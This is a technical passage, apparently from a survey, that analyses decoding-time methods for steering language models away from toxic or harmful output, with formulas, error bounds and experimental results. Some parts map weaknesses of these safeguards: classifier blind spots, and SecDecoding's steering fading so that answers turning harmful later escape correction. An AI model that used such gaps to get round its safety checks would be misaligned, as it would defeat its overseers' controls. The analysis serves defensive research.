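P(clean | x₍≤t₎) / P(toxic | x₍≤t₎) = [ P(clean | x₍<t₎) / P(toxic | x₍<t₎) ] · [ P⁺(xₜ | x₍<t₎) / P⁻(xₜ | x₍<t₎) ]

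The left side is the odds after the candidate token is added. On the right, the first bracket is the odds before it is added, and the second is the ratio that DExperts uses. The first bracket is the same for every candidate, so it drops out in the rescaling. DExperts therefore multiplies the base probability by the classifier's odds to the power α, whereas GeDi multiplies it by the classifier's probability to the power ω. The shares of toxic and clean comments drop out with the first bracket, so training the expert on nearly nine times as many comments as the anti-expert makes no direct difference.

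Unlike probabilities, which can't exceed 1, odds have no upper limit. If two harmless tokens would leave the odds at 10 to 1 and 100 to 1 in favour of clean, the corresponding probabilities are 0.91 and 0.99, so GeDi's formula at ω = 1 hardly distinguishes them. DExperts raises the second token's probability relative to the first tenfold at α = 1 and a hundredfold at α = 2. In the two-token example, if the odds were even beforehand, GeDi's formula gives A a probability of 0.43 at ω = 1, compared with 0.12 under DExperts at α = 1.

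DExperts differs most from Bayes' rule where the text is already safe. Suppose one token would leave a 1% risk that the text turns out toxic and another a 2% risk. Bayes' rule barely changes their relative weights, since the probabilities of clean text are 0.99 and 0.98. DExperts uses the odds, which are 99 to 1 and 49 to 1, so it halves the second token's weight relative to the first at α = 1 and cuts it to about a quarter at α = 2. Because it corrects for relative risk, however small the absolute risk, DExperts is likely to intervene unnecessarily, changing text that would have been safe without steering.

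Liu and colleagues argue that directly combining the models' probabilities steers better than using them to estimate a class, and DExperts did better than GeDi in their measurements. For toxicity, though, they ran GeDi with the guiding model that Krause and colleagues had released instead of training one on their own data, so the result can't be credited to the formula alone.

The ratio is a classifier in another form, so it has blind spots too, and the two training sets determine where they are. If the expert and anti-expert give a token the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the token gets no correction, however harmful the sentence. The claim that boys are better at maths than girls, for example, contains only ordinary words. If similar claims are about as common in the comments that nobody marked as toxic as in the toxic ones, DExperts will not make the sentence less likely. Borderline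 remarks like this are probably often among the disputed comments, which are in neither training set.

Errors in the other direction can be larger than in GeDi because the odds are unbounded. Mentions of homosexuality are about 4.5 times as frequent in toxic comments as in the others, according to Borkan and colleagues' figures for Civil Comments. If the experts had learned only this difference in frequency, the ratio for the word "gay" would be 1 to 4.5, and at α = 2 DExperts would divide the word's weight by about 20, nearly removing this harmless word. Real experts also consider the prefix, which can shrink or enlarge the correction, and Liu and colleagues' stricter definition of non-toxic comments would shift the proportions somewhat.

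### Prompts in place of trained experts

A language model tends to continue in the style of whatever comes before, so a developer can make an expert by placing examples in front of the prefix. Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022), in *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, ran the same GPT-2 model three times for each token: on the plain prefix, with a collection of kind sentences in front of it, and with a collection of racist, sexist and vulgar text in front of it. Calling the resulting probabilities p, p⁺ and p⁻, the steered distribution is

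P̃(xₜ) ∝ p · ( p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻) )^ω

The fraction has odds of p⁺/p⁻, so it contains the same information as the DExperts ratio, but it is bounded, as in GeDi. Unlike GeDi, it scores only the newest token, so it doesn't steer more strongly once a text looks toxic.

The toxic examples took up about 900 tokens, nearly all of the 1,024 that such models could typically process at once. Wingate and colleagues therefore replaced each collection with a soft prompt, a short series of trained vectors that the model receives as if they were tokens. They adjusted the vectors until the model's predictions matched those it made after the full text as closely as possible. This took one to four hours on a graphics processor. Even a single vector steered GPT-2 away from toxicity, often better than the full 900 tokens did. In a separate reading test, the model could still answer questions about the general theme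 of a compressed passage after the details had been lost. Wingate and colleagues suspect that a heavily compressed toxic prompt likewise keeps little besides the toxicity.

This method relies on whoever writes the examples instead of on thousands of annotators. Wingate and colleagues assembled the toxic text by hand, tried three versions and kept the longest and most varied. They expect this text to do little against subtle sexism. Their kind sentences include "Everyone loves kittens", but also one about overcoming "the perils of identity politics", which many readers would consider a political opinion. The formula favours text that resembles either sentence.

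In *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, Zhang, Zhao and Shi (2026) use optimisation to find both prompts. They tune one soft prompt to bring out safe answers and the other to bring out harmful ones, without changing the base model's weights. The contrast then depends on the small dataset used for tuning instead of on how someone words the prompts.

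### DetoxiGen: one set of weights, and subtraction of probabilities

A soft prompt can also be trained directly on labelled comments. Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, describe DetoxiGen, in which the anti-expert is the base model with 100 trained vectors in front of the prefix. For GPT-2 Large, the vectors add 128,000 parameters, whereas a separate anti-expert of the same size as the base model would add 774 million. The vectors were trained on the same roughly 160,000 toxic comments that Liu and colleagues used, and DetoxiGen needs no expert or harmless comments.

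It also makes the correction on probabilities instead of logits:

P̃ = P + α(P − P⁻)

The program sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Niu and colleagues changed the formula because the new version performed better in early trials, and they chose α = 5.

The subtraction multiplies each token's probability by 1 + α − α·P⁻/P. At α = 5 this factor can never exceed 6, so the subtraction can't raise a rare token's probability a millionfold, as the ratio can. The factor falls to zero once the anti-expert's probability reaches 1.2 times the base model's. In the two-token example, the base model gives A 0.73 and the anti-expert gives it 0.88, just over that limit, so DetoxiGen removes A altogether, whereas DExperts could only make it very unlikely. DetoxiGen may also remove a harmless word just because it is more common in online comments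 than in the base model's usual text, since there is no second set of comments to cancel the difference.

Researchers disagree about how large the guiding model should be. Niu and colleagues got the best results when the guiding model and the model it steered shared the same underlying model, and they suggest that two predictions from the same weights are more compatible. Wingate and colleagues tried every pairing of four GPT-2 sizes and found that the smallest model always steered best. The results may differ because Wingate and colleagues' guiding models imitated examples in a prompt, while Niu and colleagues' had learned from toxic comments.

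### Steering towards refusals

More recent methods instead start with base models that already refuse most harmful requests, and defend them against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round that training. *SafeDecoding* (2024) uses an expert but no anti-expert. The expert is a copy of the base model trained further on 36 harmful requests from 18 categories, with suitable responses. The method shifts the base model's probabilities part of the way towards the expert's.

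**SafeInfer.** Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEINFER*, use a harmful model instead, and steer in two phases. In the first, they run about 100 prompts through the model, each containing ten examples of a harmful question followed by a safe answer. They average the outputs of certain attention heads, the components through which a model draws information from earlier tokens, and sum the averages into one vector. During generation, the program multiplies this vector by 0.5 and adds it to the hidden state about a third of the way through the network. Unlike PPLM's changes to the hidden states, this vector stays the same at every step.

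The second phase needs a copy of the model trained on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. For each token, the program takes the higher of the probabilities from this harmful copy and the first-phase model. It rescales these values to add up to 1 and subtracts 99% of the result from the first-phase distribution. Tokens that are no more probable under the harmful copy than under the first-phase model all lose the same share of their probability, so their relative proportions don't change. The other tokens lose a larger share. If A and B start with the probabilities from the earlier example and the harmful copy matches the anti-expert, A's value falls just below zero, leaving only B. Unlike DExperts, this phase has no expert that could raise the probability of one harmless token relative to another.

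Both phases use HarmEval, a set of about 550 questions that Banerjee and colleagues wrote to match the prohibited uses listed by OpenAI and Meta. They kept only questions that GPT-4 classed as harmful and that Perspective scored at 0.7 or higher. A politely worded request for help with fraud would probably score below 0.7. A toxicity classifier thus helped select the questions used to build the vector and the harmful copy, even though the method is meant to prevent a much wider range of harm.

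**SecDecoding.** With Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, the expert pair returns, but its two models also determine when to intervene. One is a small language model of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the other is the same model after safety training on 36 harmful requests and 18 ordinary ones. For the ordinary requests, the training answers came from the small model itself, so that its behaviour there would change as little as possible. At each step the program adds αₜ(zᵉ − zᵇ) to the large model's logits, where zᵉ comes from the safety-trained model and zᵇ from the untrained one. The strength αₜ varies from token to token:

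αₜ = α_base · (1 − e^(−β·dₜ)) · e^(−γ(t−1))

Here dₜ measures how much the small models disagree. It is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, counted only for a fixed list of tokens typical of refusals, and only for those to which at least one model gives a minimum probability. Wang and colleagues set α_base and β to 10 and γ to 0.05, which gives these strengths:

| Disagreement dₜ | 1st token | 21st token | 101st token |
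|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 3.7 | 0.07 |

The two models should nearly agree on an ordinary request, so the steering barely changes the large model's output. DExperts keeps α fixed, so it does not scale back the steering in this way. The steering weakens over the course of an answer because jailbreaks mostly work by getting the model to begin with compliant words. When Wang and colleagues forced answers to open with words such as "I'm", attacks succeeded less often. By the hundredth token, however, even strong disagreement between the models has little effect, and after about 320 tokens the steering is off regardless of what they predict. An answer that starts harmlessly and becomes dangerous later would therefore get almost no correction.

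Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited by the small models' ability to recognise harmful requests. If the safety-trained model doesn't recognise one, its predictions stay close to those of the version without safety training, and dₜ stays near zero. The DExperts ratio has the same weakness, but here the low dₜ also switches the steering off.

A small model steering a much larger one can also make it refuse requests unnecessarily. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) reports that applying the logit arithmetic directly had this effect and made the large model less helpful, largely because the two models differ so much in ability. The paper's system instead chooses tokens only from a set built from both models' candidates. According to *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026), this set is either the overlap or the union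 of the two candidate lists, and the system periodically adjusts the steering strength while generating the answer.

### The need for a shared vocabulary

All these formulas combine the models' outputs entry by entry, so the entry for "her" in one model has to line up with the entry for "her" in the others. This requires the models to divide text into the same tokens. Liu and colleagues could steer GPT-3 with experts built on GPT-2 because the two share a vocabulary, but models from different developers usually don't.

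The simplest way to make the vocabularies match is to derive the guiding model from the base model, as SafeDecoding, DetoxiGen and the prompt-based methods do. However, the guiding model is then as large as the base model, and each base model needs its own. Niu and colleagues suggest correcting only the tokens that the two vocabularies share, but they did not test this.

Wang and colleagues tested a way to convert a small model's token probabilities to a large model's vocabulary. Their program turns each of the small model's tokens back into text, divides that text using the large model's vocabulary, and spreads the token's probability over the resulting pieces. They used this method to steer Alibaba's Qwen2 models with a pair of small models from Meta's Llama 3 family. They also steered GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's interface, which gave them only the five most likely tokens at each step. The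 conversion is approximate. For example, if "cannot" is one token for the small model but "can" plus "not" for the large one, "not" gains probability as the next word even though it belongs after "can".

Different model families may also word their refusals differently. Wang and colleagues explain that if the small model prefers to begin with "Sorry" and the large one with "I", the correction can lower the probability of both and make an unsafe opening more likely than either. They found this uncommon.

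## What theory says about errors in the guiding score

To see what a wrong score does to the output, suppose the base model is choosing between a harmless word, an insult that the classifier recognises and an insult that it misses. A score of 0.2 would be right for both insults, but the classifier gives the missed one 0.9, the same as the harmless word. Steering with the Bayes product then gives:

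| Token | Base model | Correct score | Classifier's score | Steered, ω = 1 | Steered, ω = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless word | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Recognised insult | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| Missed insult | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The total probability of an insult falls from 0.50 to 0.35 at ω = 1 and to 0.29 at ω = 3. At ω = 3, nearly all of the remaining probability is on the missed insult, which is more likely than it was without steering because some of the probability removed from the recognised insult moves to it. The harmless word and the missed insult have the same score, so steering doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities, and no steering strength can bring the total below 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.286. With correct scores, the total would have been 0.18 at ω = 1 and 0.01 at ω = 3.

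The general rule comes from comparing two tokens. If the classifier's score for token i is kᵢ times the correct score, then

Q(i) / Q(j) = [ Q\*(i) / Q\*(j) ] · (kᵢ / kⱼ)^ω

where Q\* is the distribution that correct scores would give. An error that inflates every candidate by the same factor cancels out. If only one score is wrong, by a factor k, that token's odds against the others are wrong by k^ω. For the missed insult k is 4.5, so its odds are 4.5 times too high at ω = 1 and about 91 times too high at ω = 3. Small errors matter too when the steering is strong. At ω = 30, the strength used in GeDi, a 10% error distorts the odds by a factor of 17, although GeDi's length normalisation shrinks the errors along with the useful differences.

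The same rule covers harmless words that the classifier wrongly flags, but a higher ω does more damage there. If a harmless word scores 0.2 instead of 0.9, its probability relative to correctly scored harmless words falls by a factor of 4.5 at ω = 1 and 91 at ω = 3. Raising ω therefore nearly eliminates the wrongly flagged word, while the missed insult stays as likely as before relative to harmless words.

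### The value function

If r is 1 when the finished text is safe and 0 when it isn't, the value function mentioned earlier is

V(x₍≤t₎) = P(r = 1 | x₍≤t₎)

where the base model writes everything after x₍≤t₎. The values of the possible next tokens, weighted by their base probabilities, always average to the value of the current prefix. In the example, the correct scores average to 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.55, so the base model has a 55% chance of finishing safely before it picks one of the three tokens.

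In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), Mudgal, Lee and colleagues at Google studied two ways to train a model to estimate V. They prove that the first, FUDGE's method, converges under regularity conditions to the same solutions as training on the true values, if the base model wrote the training texts. The second, their own, also works on texts from other sources. It trains the estimator to move its score for each prefix towards the average of its scores for the possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and uses the actual label only at the end of the text. This training requires access to the base model.

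### Three rules for using the value

**Exponential reweighting.** Mudgal and colleagues call their method controlled decoding. They looked for the next-token distribution Q that gives the best compromise between a high average value and staying close to the base model's distribution P, measured by the KL divergence:

maximise λ · E_Q[V] − KL(Q ‖ P)

The only solution is the exponential rule that several recent methods use:

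Q(xₜ) ∝ P(xₜ | x₍<t₎) · e^(λ·V(x₍≤t₎))

Since V lies between 0 and 1, a steering strength of λ can change the odds between two tokens by at most a factor of e^λ. This factor is 1.2 at λ = 0.2, 7.4 at λ = 2 and about 22,000 at λ = 10. Even when the values are exact, the rule therefore leaves some probability on a token that is certain to end in an unsafe answer, while the Bayes product would give that token zero probability.

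Mudgal and colleagues also applied the value to blocks of text. The base model writes several versions of the next block, and the program keeps the one with the highest value. They report that this method needs up to ten times fewer samples to reach the same reward as choosing among complete answers.

**Adding the value.** *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) guides each token with a reward model. As Einbinder and colleagues describe the rule, the program takes the K tokens that the base model ranks highest, gives each the score

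s(xₜ) = P(xₜ | x₍<t₎) + w · V(x₍≤t₎)

and picks the token with the highest score. The weight w is the steering strength. At w = 1, a token with a base probability of 0.001 and a value of 0.95 beats one with a base probability of 0.04 and a value of 0.90. An error of 0.05 in the value can thus hand the choice to a token that is 40 times less likely. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, group *ARGS* with methods that add the score to the logarithm of the probability. In that form, it ranks tokens exactly as exponential reweighting does.

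**A threshold.** Einbinder and colleagues' own method, value-filtered decoding, rejects candidates below a threshold c, which gives the distribution

Q(xₜ) = P(xₜ | x₍<t₎) / Z if V(x₍≤t₎) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the total base probability of the tokens that pass. They prove that, of all distributions that avoid tokens below c, this one is closest to the base model's in KL divergence.

With the classifier's faulty scores in place of V, the rules treat the three tokens as follows:

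| Rule | Harmless word | Recognised insult | Missed insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, λ = 2 | 0.646 | 0.096 | 0.258 |
| Exponential, λ = 10 | 0.714 | 0.0004 | 0.286 |
| Additive, w = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold, c = 0.5 | 0.714 | 0 | 0.286 |

Exponential reweighting and the threshold have the same floor of 0.286 as the Bayes product. The additive rule avoids the missed insult here only because the base model gives the harmless word a higher probability. If the two words' base probabilities were swapped, the rule would choose the insult every time.

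### What exact values would guarantee

Einbinder and colleagues prove two main results for the threshold rule, both assuming that the program knows the true values. The first is that, for every prompt, the filtered model is at least as likely as the base model to give a safe answer, and its probability of doing so is never below c. The proof works backwards from the end of the answer. At each step, the filter removes only tokens with values below c from a distribution whose average value is at least c, which can only raise the average. The result also requires at least one token to pass at every step. With exact values, this can fail only at the first token, because every later prefix has a value of at least c and at least one next token must have a value no lower than the average.

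The definitions imply a stronger result than the theorem states. A finished answer has a value of exactly 0 or 1, so any threshold above zero blocks the final token of every unsafe answer. If the values were exact and some first token passed, the filtered model would never finish an unsafe answer.

The other result limits unnecessary interventions. If p is the probability that the base model answers a given prompt safely, then

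P(V falls below c at some point | the answer is safe) ≤ c/(1 − c) · E[ (1 − p)/p | the answer is safe ]

With c = 0.1 and every prompt 80% safe, the bound is (0.1/0.9) · (0.2/0.8), or about 2.8%. The proof tracks the odds against a safe ending, (1 − V)/V. Among answers that do end safely, these odds behave like a gambler's money in a fair game, staying level on average. By Ville's inequality, a standard result about such games, the chance that the money ever reaches L times its starting amount is at most 1/L. The odds against safety are 1 to 4 at a value of 0.8 and 9 to 1 at a value of 0.1. That is a 36-fold increase, so the chance of it is at most 1/36, or about 2.8%.

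The average on the right equals the overall ratio of unsafe to safe answers, so the bound doesn't depend on how the risk is spread across prompts. It rises quickly with the threshold c. For a base model that is 80% safe, the bound is 25% at c = 0.5 and 100% at c = 0.8, where it guarantees nothing. With exact values, though, a high threshold would be pointless because a low one already stops every unsafe answer.

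### Small errors in the value

In practice the program has only an estimate of V. Einbinder and colleagues compare how badly the exponential and threshold rules can go wrong if no token's estimate is off by more than η. They measure the damage by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of tokens. For exponential reweighting, the distance between steering with the estimates and steering with the true values is at most

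tanh(λη/2)

where tanh is a function that starts out roughly equal to its argument and levels off at 1. With η = 0.1, the bound is 0.10 at λ = 2 and 0.46 at λ = 10. Some distributions reach it exactly, so there is no tighter bound for the general case.

The threshold rule uses only which side of c a token's estimate falls on. A token whose true value is more than η from c can't change sides, so the error has no effect if every token is that far away. Let M₊ be the total base probability of tokens whose true values are at c or up to η above it, and M₋ that of tokens up to η below it. The worst-case distance is then the larger of M₊/Z and M₋/(Z − M₊ + M₋). If most of the probability lies close to the threshold, this distance can approach 1, and the threshold rule does worse than exponential reweighting.

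Blind spots produce errors far larger than 0.1. The missed insult has a true value of 0.2 but an estimate of 0.9, so any threshold between the two wrongly lets it through. In the three-token example, the threshold rule at c = 0.5 gives a result 0.29 away from what exact values would give, compared with 0.18 for exponential reweighting at λ = 2. The threshold rule still produces fewer insults, 29% against 35%, because it removes the recognised one completely. That advantage comes from stricter filtering, not from greater tolerance of errors.

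Einbinder and colleagues also compare the average true value of the tokens chosen by the threshold filter and by exponential reweighting when an adversary moves every estimate by η towards the threshold c, and past it for tokens close to c. If the base model's average value is below c, the filter's average is higher by at least 2η(1 − M − P), where M is the probability that the filter picks a token whose true value is below c, and P is the probability that reweighting picks one above it. In simulations with 50 tokens, the gap exceeded this bound in all ten configurations they tabulated. However, the setup favours the filter, because the filter requires every token's estimate to reach c, while reweighting only has to bring the average estimate up to c.

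### Errors that build up over an answer

The bounds on distortion cover the choice of a single token, but an answer may contain hundreds. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that small errors can accumulate. In its example, the base model picks *a*, *b* or *c* at random for each token, and an answer is acceptable if it never contains *c*. The estimated value is too high by a factor of 1 + ε when the text so far ends in *a*, and exact otherwise. With ε = 0.1, sampling from the Bayes product then gives *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The distance from the correct distribution over whole answers grows with ε√n, where n is the number of tokens. For ε = 0.1, it is about 0.19 at 100 tokens, 0.37 at 400 and 0.77 at 2,500.

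The error changes which acceptable answers the model gives, but it doesn't make them unsafe, since none of these answers contains c. In a real system, an estimator that gives slightly higher scores to one turn of phrase could shift the style of long answers this way.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that the error doesn't grow with length if the scores are consistent, meaning that they are the exact values for some other definition of acceptable text. A blind spot can produce such scores. Suppose a certain insult is labeled clean and the guiding model learns the labels perfectly. Its scores are then the exact values for the faulty labels, and steering at ω = 1 samples from the answers that are acceptable under those labels. The insult stays as common, relative to other accepted text, as it is in the base model's output. Better training on the same labels can't help, because the guiding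 model already predicts them perfectly.

A score that arrives late can be worse than one that is the wrong size. In another of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, each token's score is the true value from one token earlier. Every candidate for the next token then gets the same score, so steering has no effect, even though each score is within a factor of two of the truth. A classifier that detects an insult only after the next word has this problem. Einbinder and colleagues' estimator may have a mild form of it, because they trained it with a penalty on differences between the scores of neighbouring tokens. They say the penalty improves calibration.

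A late score can still reveal that the previous token was a mistake. Rohatgi and colleagues use this in a method called VGB, which sometimes deletes the last token instead of adding another. VGB takes a random walk through the tree of partial answers, moving forward or back with probabilities that depend on the base model and the estimated values. The researchers prove that this prevents a broad class of errors from growing with length. In tests on balanced brackets and on writing test cases for Python code, VGB matched the intended distribution better than simpler methods. But the proof requires a correct score for the finished answer, which a classifier can't provide if it misjudges that kind of text.

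### Setting the threshold from safe answers

The 2.8% bound holds only for exact values, so Einbinder and colleagues use another method to limit unnecessary interventions in practice. They let the base model answer a set of held-out prompts and keep the answers that a judge calls safe. For each of these, they record the lowest estimated value at any point in the answer. The filter would have interfered with the answer if, and only if, that minimum is below the threshold. They then choose the highest threshold for which the number of safe answers below it is at most

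⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1

where n is the number of safe answers, α the share of unnecessary interventions they are willing to accept, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 860 safe answers and α = 0.05, at most 42 may fall below the threshold, so it sits at the 43rd-lowest minimum.

This method, conformal risk control, keeps the probability of interfering with a new safe answer at or below α, however poor the estimator is. The only condition is that new safe answers come from the same source as the held-out ones. The measured rate stayed close to α throughout the experiments.

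The guarantee covers only false positives, so an estimator that assigned values at random would satisfy it and do nothing for safety. It also limits only the average false positive rate over all safe answers. If 5% of safe answers mention gay people and the estimator flags only those, the filter can interfere with every one of them and still meet a limit of α = 0.05. To prevent this, a developer would have to calibrate separately for each group or topic, which requires knowing in advance which ones the estimator might misjudge.

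Chittepu and colleagues calibrate a limit on harm instead. Their method, LARA, combines a helpfulness model's score, r, with a harm model's score, c, as r − λc. It searches for the λ at which the average harm score on a small set of prompts meets a chosen budget. This λ is exactly right for the ideal distribution over complete answers, but Chittepu and colleagues call the token-by-token version a heuristic, because an exact version would have to account for every possible continuation. They also warn that the calibration may be sensitive to differences between the calibration prompts and those that users send. And because the budget applies to the harm model's score, harm that this model misses doesn't count toward it.

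The strongest-sounding guarantee has the same limit. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, describe InferenceGuard, which gives each answer a safety budget, deducts from it for every unsafe step and heavily penalises any continuation once the budget is gone. They prove that an ideal version stays within the budget with probability approaching one. The proof takes as given the cost function, which sets the deduction for each step, and in their experiments a language model supplied it. If that model assigns no cost to a kind of insult, an answer full of such insults still counts as safe under the guarantee. The practical system also only approximates the ideal one, and it reached a safety rate of 91% with Alpaca-7B and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3.

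### What the experiments measured

Einbinder and colleagues tested value-filtered decoding with three base models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 4 E4B) on prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, three datasets for research on harmful answers. They trained the value estimator on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 sampled answers each. For comparison, they ran controlled decoding, ARGS and CARDS, which accepts or rejects each token with a probability that depends on its value. All the methods used the same estimator.

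The threshold rule kept answers much closer to the base model's than the other methods did. At α = 0.05, it left 81% to 85% of answers unchanged, whereas the others changed every answer. Some of that difference probably comes from random sampling. The threshold rule keeps the base model's first draw if it passes, but controlled decoding draws 40 candidates and samples among them, so it could produce a different answer even if all the values were equal. The threshold rule's balance of safety and helpfulness was similar to or better than the other methods' on two datasets and no better on PKU-SafeRLHF.

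On HH-RLHF, where 84% of the base model's answers were safe, the results at 40 candidates per token were:

| Limit on unnecessary interventions, α | Safe answers | Helpful answers | Answers left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 50% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 48% | 64% |
| 0.45 | 94% | 45% | 44% |
| 0.85 | 96% | 42% | 13% |

At α = 0.05, safety did not measurably improve. With exact values, a threshold of about 0.2 would have stopped almost every unsafe answer within the same limit. Errors in the estimated values must therefore account for nearly all of the gap between this ideal and the measured result. At α = 0.45, the filter interfered with roughly 38 safe answers per hundred prompts to gain nine or ten additional safe ones. Not all of those changes did harm, and the helpfulness figures are hard to interpret because the grader counted refusals to help with a crime as unhelpful.

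The estimator's test results show the same weakness. With a cut-off of 0.5, it missed between 22% and 47% of the answers that the judge called unsafe, depending on the dataset and the part of the answer. It still missed 24% to 41% in the last quarter of the answer, when little remained to predict. The expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability of safety and the observed frequency, ranged from 0.13 to 0.20. This average already exceeds 0.1, and the theoretical comparison needs a limit on the largest error for any token, so η = 0.1 looks optimistic for this estimator.

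To test robustness directly, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the values at every step, in amounts from a quarter of the values' normal variation to twice that variation. With three datasets and five noise levels, the threshold rule produced more safe answers than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 settings. Three of those settings had no added noise, so the score with noise was 11 out of 12. The shares of safe answers at the two extremes were:

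| Dataset | Base model | Threshold, no noise | Threshold, most noise | Controlled decoding, no noise | Controlled decoding, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

Without noise, the threshold rule did better than controlled decoding, but noise hurt it more on PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. Each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, and the gaps were mostly larger than chance would explain only on PKU-SafeRLHF. Controlled decoding also ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest of the five strengths in the main experiments. Einbinder and colleagues chose this value so that the two rules would have similar values of c. At that strength, controlled decoding can change the odds between two tokens by at most 22%, so it barely steers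 and noise can do it little harm. The test didn't cover high λ, where the theory predicts trouble for exponential reweighting.

Random noise is also a mild error for a filter that checks every token, because the noise is drawn afresh each time. If it lets an unsafe word through, one of the next few checks will probably stop the answer. A blind spot gives the same wrong score at every check, so a test of blind spots would have to raise the values for one kind of harmful text throughout and count how much of it got through. Added noise also doesn't reproduce the risk of over-optimisation, in which a system that samples many answers ends up selecting for the scorer's mistakes.

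The experiments couldn't reveal blind spots in Llama 3.1 8B either, because the same model labelled the training data, picked out the safe answers for calibration and judged the results. Einbinder and colleagues checked 280 of its verdicts and agreed with 256 (91%), after revising its instructions by hand to improve agreement. In at least one deliberate simplification, those instructions count any answer with an explicit slur as unsafe, even if it quotes the word to explain why it is offensive. An estimator trained on these labels learns to steer away from such explanations, and the judge scores the result as an improvement in safety.

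In the three-token example, a grader that misses the same insult as the classifier would count only the recognised one. By that count, steering would cut insults from 30% to 9% at ω = 1 and to 0.5% at ω = 3. The true rate would fall from 50% to 35% at ω = 1 and to 29% at ω = 3.

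## Controlled experiments on how much unsafe text steering removes

In 2021, Liu and colleagues compared steering methods using GPT-2 Large as the base model and a random sample of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They generated 25 continuations per prompt with each method and scored them with Perspective API. PPLM was so slow that they ran it on only 1,000 prompts. To compare steering with retraining, they also continued training GPT-2 on the 2% of web documents with the lowest Perspective scores.

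| Method | Chance of at least one toxic continuation | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 0.527 | 25 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.520 | 33 |
| Non-toxic expert writing alone | 0.464 | 0.485 | 41 |
| Further training on clean text | 0.360 | 0.428 | 31 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 60 |
| DExperts without an expert | 0.191 | 0.352 | 52 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.118 | 0.302 | 38 |
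| DExperts, large experts | 0.128 | 0.314 | 32 |

With large experts, DExperts cut the share of prompts that led to a toxic continuation by three quarters, while perplexity rose from 25 to 32. Assuming, as before, that every continuation carries an equal and independent risk, that risk fell from about 2.9% to 0.5%. PPLM had almost no effect. GeDi removed more than half of the toxic cases but more than doubled the perplexity. Small experts, with about a sixth of the base model's parameters, reduced toxicity slightly more than the large ones but produced less fluent text.

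Most of the reduction seems to come from the anti-expert. When the non-toxic expert wrote the continuations alone, 46% of prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation. When only the anti-expert steered GPT-2, 19% did, although the 25 continuations of each prompt became more alike.

The methods were not compared on quite equal terms. Liu and colleagues chose DExperts' steering strength after examining the trade-off between toxicity and fluency. They tuned PPLM on only twenty prompts because it was slow to run, and they ran GeDi with its recommended settings. Those settings include a penalty on repeated words, which probably raised GeDi's perplexity, and a filter threshold of 0.8, although Krause and colleagues had needed 0.97 for one of their own toxicity guides.

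The result also held for GPT-3 Ada, which Liu and colleagues steered with the same GPT-2 experts. The chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 0.515 to 0.111. They also trained experts on five smaller datasets, from about 41,000 to 10 million tokens, and tested them on 1,000 prompts. Experts trained on roughly 650 toxic comments had already matched GeDi, and toxicity fell further as the datasets grew.

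Because Perspective makes known errors, Liu and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare pairs of continuations. For each of 120 prompts, they compared DExperts twice with each of four alternatives: unsteered GPT-2, PPLM, GeDi and the retrained model. Three raters judged each of the 960 comparisons. They rated DExperts less toxic than unsteered GPT-2 10% more often than the reverse, and found the two equally fluent. They also rated DExperts less toxic than each of the other methods.

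The 10% difference isn't directly comparable with the drop from 0.520 to 0.128, because the automatic measure takes the worst of 25 continuations, while a rater saw only one from each model. If only a few percent of unsteered continuations are toxic, most pairs contain nothing toxic for steering to remove.

Krause and colleagues used human raters to test GeDi's effect on toxicity in 2020. They steered the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on openings of toxic comments that were hard for a classifier to label. Raters scored 100 texts per model from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic). The average was 1.45 without steering, 1.17 with a guide trained partly as a classifier, and 1.13 with a guide trained only to predict text. Writing quality, on a scale of 1 to 4, averaged 3.23 without steering, 3.44 with the first guide, and 3.25 with the second. GeDi's high perplexity in the later comparison therefore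 doesn't mean that readers always find its text worse.

### Tests against jailbreaks

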